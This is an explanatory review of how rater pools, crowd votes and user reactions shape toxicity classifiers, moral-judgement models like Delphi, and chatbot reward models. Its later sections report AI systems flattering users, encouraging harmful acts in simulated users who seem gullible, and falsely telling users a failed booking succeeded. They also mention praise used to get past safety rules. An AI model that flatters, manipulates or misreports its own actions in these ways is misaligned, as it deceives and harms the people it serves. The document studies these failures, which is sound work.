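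Small average differences between rater pools can hide large differences on individual comments, in both directions. The African American and control pools differed by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools for 12.5%. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, found toxicity in a sarcastic remark about a White gunman being described as mentally ill. The reverse happened with a comment pointing out that a killer was Black and his victims White, which all five African American raters and no control raters found toxic.

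Some of these gaps are due to chance, because each panel had only five people. On comments where individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, two panels of five from the same population would differ by at least a point about 8% of the time. Identity probably explains some of the rest. Of the comments with large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those where the pools' averages were equal. But comments that mention an identity may also divide people within each pool.

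The company gave candidates 50 screening questions with set answers and chose the highest scorers as raters, which may have narrowed the gaps. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening, but candidates whose general idea of toxicity differed from Jigsaw's were still less likely to be chosen.

Goyal and colleagues also trained one classifier on each pool's ratings and compared their AUC on three tests.

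| Classifier | Simple sentences naming identities | HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was the best of the three on the first two tests and the worst on Civil Comments. The Civil Comments result is hard to interpret because that test's labels came from a general crowd. If LGBTQ raters are right to disagree with that crowd about some comments, the test counts the classifier as wrong when it correctly agrees with them.

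Knowledge of one group did not always carry over to another. The African American pool's classifier performed better than the control pool's on harmless sentences containing "Muslim", but worse on those containing "gay" and "queer". The LGBTQ pool's classifier performed better than the control pool's on all three words, though only slightly on "gay". A developer who recruits one minority to label comments about all minorities could therefore make some errors worse.

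### Activists as expert raters

Waseem (2016) compared labels for tweets from feminist and anti-racist activists, another kind of specialist, with labels from amateurs. The amateurs were more likely to label a tweet racist or sexist. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better. This fits the idea that people who study hate speech can distinguish it from language that is merely crude, but a classifier can also score well because its labels follow a consistent rule, even if the rule is wrong.

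Three years later, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained the same simple type of classifier on five collections of labelled tweets, including the activists'. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million "Black-aligned" and 14.5 million "White-aligned" tweets, sorted by the language each user tended to write in.

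| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Researchers, from the same search for tweets | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Researchers, from another search | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers, 2017 collection | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowd workers, 2018 collection | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

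The classifier trained on activists' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may be prone to biases similar to those of academics and crowd workers. The datasets differ in their labels and in how researchers found the tweets, so the ratios are not a sound basis for ranking the three kinds of rater by bias.

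The activists' labels and the first set of researchers' labels are the most comparable, since both cover sexism and some of the same tweets. With the activists' labels, the share of tweets flagged was about three quarters lower for both groups of users. The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 1.1, but the ratio rose slightly, and Black users' tweets were still about twice as likely to be flagged as White users' tweets.

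Waseem's result and this one are therefore compatible. Experts can apply a label less often without treating dialects more equally, and they can know a lot about sexism without knowing African American English. They also cannot correct the selection of tweets, which were found here by searching for seventeen words and phrases.

Davidson and colleagues had no correct labels for the tweets they tested, so the ratio of two compares how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly. One common sexist insult appeared in 1.7% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of White-aligned ones. Among tweets containing it, the activists' classifier flagged 35% of the Black-aligned tweets and 29% of the White-aligned ones, a ratio of 1.2. Much of the overall gap may come from how often such words appear in each group's tweets. Whether flagging a tweet is a mistake depends on how the word is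 meant, and people often use this one casually.

To test whether expertise reduces dialect bias, researchers would need to collect labels for the same tweets from activists and crowd workers, train the same classifier separately on each set of labels, and compare the two versions' errors on new tweets labelled by people who know the dialect. Until someone does this, the evidence supports using experts because they understand a concept, but not assuming they are free of bias.

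### Improving labels while keeping one per comment

Most developers want a single label per comment, and they can try to improve it through instructions, recruitment or statistics.

The dialect experiment suggests that better instructions can correct misunderstandings, but instructions have limits. The crowd workers who labelled the 2017 collection were told to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, not particular words. The classifier trained on their labels still had the largest racial gaps of the five. Davidson and colleagues blame this partly on the list of hateful terms used to find the tweets, which brought in a disproportionate number written in African American English.

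Balanced recruitment matters more for some aggregation methods than for others. If a developer drew five raters at random for each comment from a population that is 13.4% African American, the US share that Goyal and colleagues used, about 49% of comments would get no African American rater, and African Americans would be a majority on only 2%. The average over many comments would reflect the population, but a majority vote would almost always follow the other raters. Assigning comments about a group to members of that group avoids this, but the labels then reflect the group's standard instead of the population's.

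The statistical approach gives some raters more influence than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. It can start from the majority vote and count how often each rater disagrees with it. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with fewer apparent errors, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

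In a simplified version, both labels are equally common and a rater is correct with the same probability, a, whichever label is right. The weight of that rater's vote is then

ln[a/(1 − a)]

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, which makes sense if they click at random. But the method cannot distinguish a careless rater from one who knows something the others don't.

Suppose ten people rate 1,000 comments, and each makes random mistakes on 5% of them. 100 of the comments contain a dialect phrase that the two raters who speak the dialect find harmless and the other eight find offensive, so the majority vote labels these comments toxic. The eight agree with the majority label about 95% of the time. The two speakers agree with it on 95% of the ordinary comments but only 5% of the dialect ones, or 86% overall. If votes are weighted by the log-odds of agreeing with the majority,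 each speaker's vote gets a weight of 1.82, while each of the others' gets 2.94.

If five of the eight call a comment toxic, while the other three and both speakers call it harmless, a plain vote is tied at five each. The weighted vote gives a 90% probability that the comment is toxic, because the method has rated the only two people who understand the phrase as unreliable.

This happens because the method assumes that every comment has one correct label and that raters make their mistakes independently. When eight people share a misreading, it treats their ratings as eight independent pieces of evidence. If eight of the ten had spoken the dialect, the same calculation would have rated the two who didn't as less reliable. Developers can reduce the problem by estimating reliability on comments that members of the target population have already labelled. Jury learning and the DICES dataset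 keep track of which raters gave which ratings instead of forcing a single answer.

### The end of Perspective and the move to language models

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February and is not directly helping users move to another service. On *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support page for forum software, users discuss switching to general language models.

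Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's raters were. Hartmann and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders can measure its biases but cannot tell whether they came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of text. Jigsaw also did not always announce when it had retrained the model. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number classified as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to keep some record for later study.

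Newer classifiers built on language models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, work from a written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. A forum could allow members to use a reclaimed slur among themselves by saying so in its policy, instead of collecting thousands of new labels. The classifier would still need to know who was speaking to whom, which is often unclear from the text alone. Hartmann and colleagues write that whoever writes the policy chooses the definition, and that people track changes to these policies no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model. They do not test the newer classifiers, so their paper does not show whether the dialect gaps of 2019 have narrowed.

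Crowd workers' old labels may also affect language models indirectly. Google, DeepMind and Cohere have reported using Perspective or a related method to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Since Perspective flags African American English and LGBTQ people's writing too often, this filtering removes a disproportionate amount of both. A language model trained on the remaining text learns from fewer examples of how these communities use words. If a developer then turns it into a toxicity classifier, it may misread these communities' writing even if the new policy is fair and the training labels include none of Perspective's scores.

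## Community votes and crowd answers as labels for everyday morality

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were part of and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The strangers answer voluntarily, so developers can get a steady supply of moral judgements without paying for them. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) turned six months of these posts into a dataset of 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes.

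### From comments to vote counts

Readers vote by writing one of five abbreviations in a comment. The shares below come from a sample of 2,500 stories.

| Verdict | Who is in the wrong | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | The author of the post | 29.8% |
| NTA | The other party | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone | 4.8% |
| NAH | No one | 8.9% |
| INFO | The reader needs more information | 2.1% |

Lourie and colleagues wrote a program that searched comments for these abbreviations and for phrases with the same meaning. It counted only direct replies to the post, which are more likely to be relevant and independent than replies to other comments. If a comment contained two verdicts, the program took the first, unless a word such as "but" between them signalled a change of mind. Posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments, so the team used the original text, which a bot on the forum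 preserves. In a manual check, 91% of the votes the program counted as YTA were correct, and the program found 91% of all actual YTA votes.

One author shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak, and a friend called this rude. All seven voters blamed the salesperson.

### Why the team kept the split

Half of the stories have eight votes or fewer, so the winning verdict depends partly on luck. Suppose 60% of readers would blame the author and 40% the other party. Eight random voters would then choose the less popular verdict 17% of the time and tie 23% of the time. A majority label also hides that many stories divide readers. Lourie and colleagues therefore wanted a model to predict the share of votes for each verdict.

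Training on these shares, called soft labels, helped a little. The log loss of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fell from 1.043 with majority labels to 1.027. Treating every vote as a separate training example gave 1.045, no better than majority labels, probably because some stories have thousands more votes than others, and a story with 5,000 votes then counts as much as 625 stories with eight votes each.

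The team also tried an output layer that gives a range of plausible values for the share of readers who would blame the author. With an ordinary layer, a score of 0.5 can mean that half of readers would, or that the model is uncertain whether all or none would. The new layer separates these two cases, and its log loss was also 1.027.

Even a perfect model could not predict every voter, so Lourie and colleagues developed a method called BEST to estimate the best score that disagreement allows. It first estimates how all potential voters would split on each story. If a verdict got Y of a story's N votes, its expected share is

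(α + Y)/(A + N)

Here α is a number for that verdict, fitted to the whole dataset, and A is the sum of the α values over the five verdicts. The α values work like a few extra votes that follow the usual split of opinion, so a story with three votes isn't treated as unanimous when all three agree. BEST then draws many plausible sets of shares around the resulting shares, scores each set as if a model had predicted it, and averages the scores.

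The best attainable log loss came out at 0.74. The best model reached 1.03, and assigning equal probability to all five verdicts gives 1.61. A model that ignored the story and always predicted the verdict shares in the table would score about 1.13, if the average story splits as the table does. Measured from that baseline, the best model covered only about a quarter of the distance to the best attainable score.

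### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi, first released in 2021, judges short descriptions of everyday actions. It answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a compilation of 1.7 million judgements from four main datasets (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025).

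| Source | What it contains | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, labelled for offensive content and stereotypes | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios with a clear answer | 21,000 |

People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because the team's software generated some from existing rules. For example, it changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and gave the new version the opposite answer.

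Many of the situations came from the same Reddit forum. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, found that it supplied much or all of the material for Social Chemistry and Moral Stories. But paid crowd workers, not the forum's users, supplied the judgements. Jiang and colleagues describe these workers as mainly educated, white and from the US, relying on earlier papers' reports because they could not contact the original workers.

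On 1,000 examples not used in its training, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Three crowd workers checked each of Delphi's answers, and the majority decided whether it was right. The figure therefore measures how well Delphi matches crowd workers' judgments, including any bias they share. Some of Delphi's lead may also come from learning the dataset's conventions. GPT-3, an older model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when given a few examples from the Norm Bank.

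### Failures after release

Jiang and colleagues put Delphi online, and users soon found strange answers. Nautilus reported that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as "bad" but "becoming a cyborg" as "acceptable". Delphi also had trouble with questions that people rarely get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

To measure social bias, the team combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer for 1.3% of the combinations, and for 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore reflect real conditions, such as many poor people being denied their rights, rather than what Delphi's labellers wanted.

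The team then trained a new version, Delphi+, on 78,131 questions from users of the public demo, many of them about gender, race or religion. This reduced the error rate on the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The workers who labelled these questions saw Delphi's answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This saves effort, but workers may accept a doubtful answer that they would not have given on their own.

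### Whose judgements these are

Scruples stores the number of votes for each verdict but nothing about the voters, so it offers no evidence about how their age, gender or nationality affects the verdicts. Voters also choose which stories to comment on. A model can learn from these votes, at most, what people who comment on this forum think of the stories they choose. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may not suit another. The stories are also a selection and focus heavily on partners, relatives and friends.

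Voters hear only one side of each conflict. They blame the other party nearly twice as often as the author. This may be because authors describe themselves favourably, or because people who behaved well are more willing to post, and we can't separate the two explanations using the votes alone. A direct test would show some voters the original story and others the same conflict as the other party would tell it. Researchers have run this test on language models, but those results don't measure how much hearing one side sways human voters.

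Early comments could influence later ones, because readers can see them before voting. The forum places the comments below the reply form, which may reduce this influence, but Lourie and colleagues did not measure it. To do so, researchers would need to hide the comments from some voters at random. Comparing early votes with later ones would not be enough, since they could agree just because both groups read the same story.

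Such influence would also distort BEST, which assumes that votes are independent. Suppose readers are evenly divided on a type of story, but later voters follow the first few, so each story ends up with a 90% majority for one side or the other. With enough votes, BEST would estimate the best attainable log loss at about 0.33. But a model given only the story has no information about which side the early voters took, so it can do no better than predict 50%, for a log loss of 0.69.

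The evidence is clearer for the Norm Bank's reliance on US crowd workers. Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the views of part of the US population and matches views in non-English-speaking countries less well.

Quality checks can narrow the range of views further. For a second part of Scruples, crowd workers chose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. The team vetted them with a method that rates workers' reliability by how much they agree with one another. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a worker with an unusual moral outlook can look like a careless one.

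### Can an average tell people what is right?

Talat and colleagues argue that systems like Delphi would be unsafe no matter how accurate they became. Averaging people's guesses works for an ox's weight, which has one true value, but an average of moral judgements tends to reflect the status quo. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model that learned from their judgements could treat discrimination against Roma as acceptable.

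Delphi's developers presented it as descriptive, a model of what people think is right. Talat and colleagues reply that an answer such as "it's wrong" is an instruction about what not to do, so the system is normative whatever its developers intend. Diverse raters make a description more complete, but they don't help to produce a norm, because one consistent standard can't include conflicting judgements. Societies also revise their ethics through debate, and users cannot argue with a model or hold it responsible.

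They also object that some of Delphi's answers are not about morality. It labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy. That is sensible health advice, but the drinker does nothing unethical.

In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of US participants. They do not endorse those judgements, and they say Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions. They defend learning from examples by arguing that writing rules would give researchers' own values more influence. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgements. Rawls later added that principles of justice should correct those judgements, and Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi needs the same kind of correction.

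They tested this with a hybrid system that combines Delphi's answers with rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. The system looks for the largest set of judgements that do not contradict one another, then takes a majority vote among them. Its accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi's on difficult questions from the demo and 2.0 points lower on the Norm Bank.

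The reply amounts to accepting much of the criticism, since a description that principles must correct cannot be the standard of what is right. Somebody also has to choose those principles. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's only to show that the approach works, and that other rules would do.

Descriptive labels are still useful despite this criticism. A developer who wants to predict how a community will react to a post needs that community's typical judgement. Delphi's answers could be made clearer with wording such as "most US crowd workers would call this wrong", but that would not help when software acts on the judgement directly. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, so the crowd workers' average determined what readers saw.

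### The same verdict for different reasons

ETHICS, one of the Norm Bank's sources, was an early test of whether language models could predict moral judgements. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) observe that a reader or model can solve many ETHICS scenarios from surface clues, such as particular words, without weighing the moral question.

To study the reasons behind judgements, the team selected 500 scenarios that were harder to solve in this way. Three people judged each scenario and gave their reasons, and so did several language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another.

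Their reasons differed more, especially when judging whether an excuse was reasonable. In one scenario, a person claims not to have to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common reason, at 38%, while these three models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

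A model might reject the excuse of a driver who stole a car because the excuse is irrelevant or because stealing is wrong, and training on a label that records only the verdict rewards both reasons equally. If the driver had borrowed the car, the excuse would be just as irrelevant, but a model that had rejected it because stealing is wrong might accept it. Forum comments often explain the voter's reasoning, but Scruples reduces each one to a vote. The criteria that philosophers wrote for MoReBench do record reasoning.

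Disagreement among the annotators about reasons weakens the study's evidence of a gap between people and models. When annotators chose the moral principles that applied to an excuse, their choices overlapped by 0.27 on average, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between annotators and models was 0.24. The study had only five annotators, all with a Central European background. Machidon and colleagues point out that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

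### Forum verdicts as a test of flattery

Researchers also use the forum's verdicts to test whether chatbots flatter their users. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much. One of its tests gives chatbots posts in which the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong. The eight models in the study found no fault with the poster in 42% of these cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. Chatbots may learn this habit partly from users' reactions to their replies.

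The result depends on the forum's verdicts being right. If voters tend to favour the person telling the story, a verdict against that person is fairly strong evidence of fault, because voters heard only the storyteller's side. But if the forum attracts people who enjoy condemning strangers, some of the chatbots' leniency may be justified.

A second ELEPHANT test depends less on the verdicts. It pairs a post with a version of the same conflict told by the other party, and counts how often a chatbot sides with the narrator both times. If either party did something wrong, at least one of those answers is mistaken. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used 1,000 of these pairs and 1,000 posts from the first test to compare how chatbots behave in their ordinary interface and through the API that software developers use.

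The paired test can also reveal problems that simpler consistency checks miss. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to produce better moral arguments, using the model itself to judge which arguments were better. On difficult dilemmas, training reduced how often the model changed its verdict when the two options appeared in reverse order, from 14.3% of cases to 6.6%. But the model still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of the paired stories, compared with 45.3% before training. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced that figure to 26.8%, but with those examples it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%.

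## User reactions as training labels for chatbot reward models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model. An April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

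OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may all have contributed to the flattery. Besides the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, these included better use of ChatGPT's memory and of newer data. OpenAI says user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. We therefore cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

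Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline tests. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different users, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this decision wrong.

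The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of label used in the new reward signal.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

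### Love reactions as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from its Meta AI chatbot would get a Love reaction, a heart that users can add by pressing and holding the reply. About one reply in 1,000 gets one, so the team raised the share to 10% in its training set of a million examples. The team labeled the rest as zeros, although a missing heart usually means only that the user did not react.

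The team chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of their first-day replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three used a helpfulness model with a weight of 0.7 and a safety model with a weight of 0.3, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. Only the weight of the Love model differed. They tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users and ran separate tests of helpfulness and safety.

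| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. At the smaller weight, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues prefer the smaller weight because it reduced helpfulness only slightly, though safety violations rose about as much as they did at the larger weight.

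The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and tended to close the conversation. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes responded to gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly.

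The reward model was good at the task it was trained for. Across ten other versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions. But Love reactions are a poor measure of some qualities of a good reply. The model was bad at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data with a simple safety classifier helped only slightly, so the team left them in and relied on the safety model to compensate.

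### Reactions to the conversation rather than the reply

A later Meta project went further and rejected such models as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether they would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up.

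In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up ranked chatbot versions much as the model trained on annotators' labels did. But Nie and colleagues found that models of user behaviour had biases a chatbot could exploit if it trained directly on their scores.

Delayed reactions are one source of error in labels taken from user feedback. Users often give no thumbs-up when a chatbot asks what they need, then give one to the concrete answer that follows. The clarifying question gets no credit, even if the good answer depended on it. A reward model trained on these reactions learns to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

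Users also often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The reward model then learns to reward pleasantries for their own sake. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy OpenAI reported, and it resembles the pattern behind Meta AI's repeated goodbyes.

The share of reactions that are positive differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 80% of reactions are positive in role-play and 40% in image generation, with equal numbers of reactions in each. A model that scores replies only by the kind of conversation would score a random liked reply above a random disliked one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But it could not rank two replies to the same request.

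Users' moods also carry over from earlier turns. Someone who is delighted with the chatbot will probably approve of its next reply, and someone who is annoyed may dislike even a good one. The reward model can predict these reactions from the earlier messages while making little use of the reply it is supposed to judge.

Paid raters avoid some of these biases, since they have to judge every reply in their batch, including the clarifying questions.

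### How training enlarges a small preference

A chatbot can become much more biased than the people whose judgements it learned from. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot with a reward model built from human judgements.

They consider a prompt in which the user states or implies something false. Some possible replies agree with the user, and others correct the mistake. Let P be the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing reply to a particular correcting one. Their measure of bias, B, is the average log-odds of this preference:

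B = average of ln[P/(1 − P)]

The average covers all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, weighted by how often the chatbot would write them before this training. B is zero if raters are evenly split on every pair, and positive if they prefer the agreeing reply overall.

A standard reward model scores replies so that the difference between two scores matches the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters' preferences fit this form exactly, agreeing replies score B higher on average than correcting ones, a difference called the reward gap. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training then multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

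Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every such pair, so that B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the chatbot agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time before training, which makes the odds of agreement 0.25. Training multiplies these odds by 1.5 to the power of β, so the chatbot agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. At β = 10 it gives the correction only 6% of the time, although raters chose the correction in 40% of comparisons.

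The increase also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with the mistake to begin with. A chatbot that initially did so in only 1 of 1,000 replies would still do so less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

A reward that favours corrections on average can still increase agreement. Suppose, in the same example, that one in ten of the agreeing replies is so reckless that raters prefer it to a correction only 1% of the time. B falls to −0.09, and very light training makes the chatbot agree slightly less often. At β = 5, however, it agrees 63% of the time, because training has nearly eliminated the reckless replies and made the other agreeing replies more common. Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. As β grows, these averages depend increasingly on the highest scores.

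Shapira and colleagues measured how common reward gaps are by adding pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer the user believed, to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher on average and reduced it on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore makes a chatbot more truthful when corrections score higher.

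This theory is about raters who compare two replies, whereas a user who gives a thumbs-up judges only one. But the part about optimisation applies to any reward, including one trained on thumbs or hearts. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the reply, because people who hold a false belief may prefer replies that share it. Users who rate their own conversations are always judging replies to prompts they wrote.

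### What users notice and what they praise

Developers still have good reasons to want users' reactions. The reactions cost nothing to collect, keep arriving, and come from people with real problems, whereas an annotator has to imagine whether an answer would have helped. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is mainly a warning, but it adds that user feedback could help a chatbot adapt to each person's preferences.

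Real conversations also reveal faults that annotators can miss or even encourage with their labels. Nie and colleagues found that their model often answered Hindi prompts in English, and that their reward model was biased towards such replies. After they added new comparisons to correct the reward model and training examples based on failures in real conversations, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. User feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to recognise the problem with GPT-4o within days.

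People also give feedback in their messages to the chatbot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat comes from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models. The researchers labelled each user message after the first in 109 conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request.

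Praise was rarer and harder to trust. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in the wider collections, then measured the toxicity of the requests with Perspective. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering improper requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, some users trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules used praise to encourage it to continue. Training on this praise would reward harmful replies. The size of the effect is uncertain because the language model correctly sorted only about 55% of messages in the hand-labelled conversations into positive feedback, negative feedback or neither.

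Training on this feedback had mixed results. The researchers trained a small model, Vicuna, to favour the kinds of replies users had praised and avoid the kinds they had criticised. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, hardly changed. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, its score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 when trained on WildChat data and to 21.3 when trained on LMSYS data. Another small model, Mistral, improved or stayed about the same.

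Complaints contain more information than a thumbs-down because they often explain what was wrong. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini use the complaints to rewrite the criticised replies, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.38 when it was trained on answers GPT-4o-mini gave to the same requests without seeing the complaints. On WildBench it scored lower, 23.4 compared with 28.0, possibly because training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

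### Models that learn which users to exploit

A chatbot usually has more information about its user than it would about a paid rater, and it can use this information to get a better reaction. Williams and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models.

In one simulation, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers had only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging them. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

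A model can learn different errors for different kinds of users because conversations contain clues about the user, just as a toxicity classifier can learn different errors for different dialects. An average over all users would barely show the problem. In standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model scored the same as the original.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book something, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell users the booking had succeeded.

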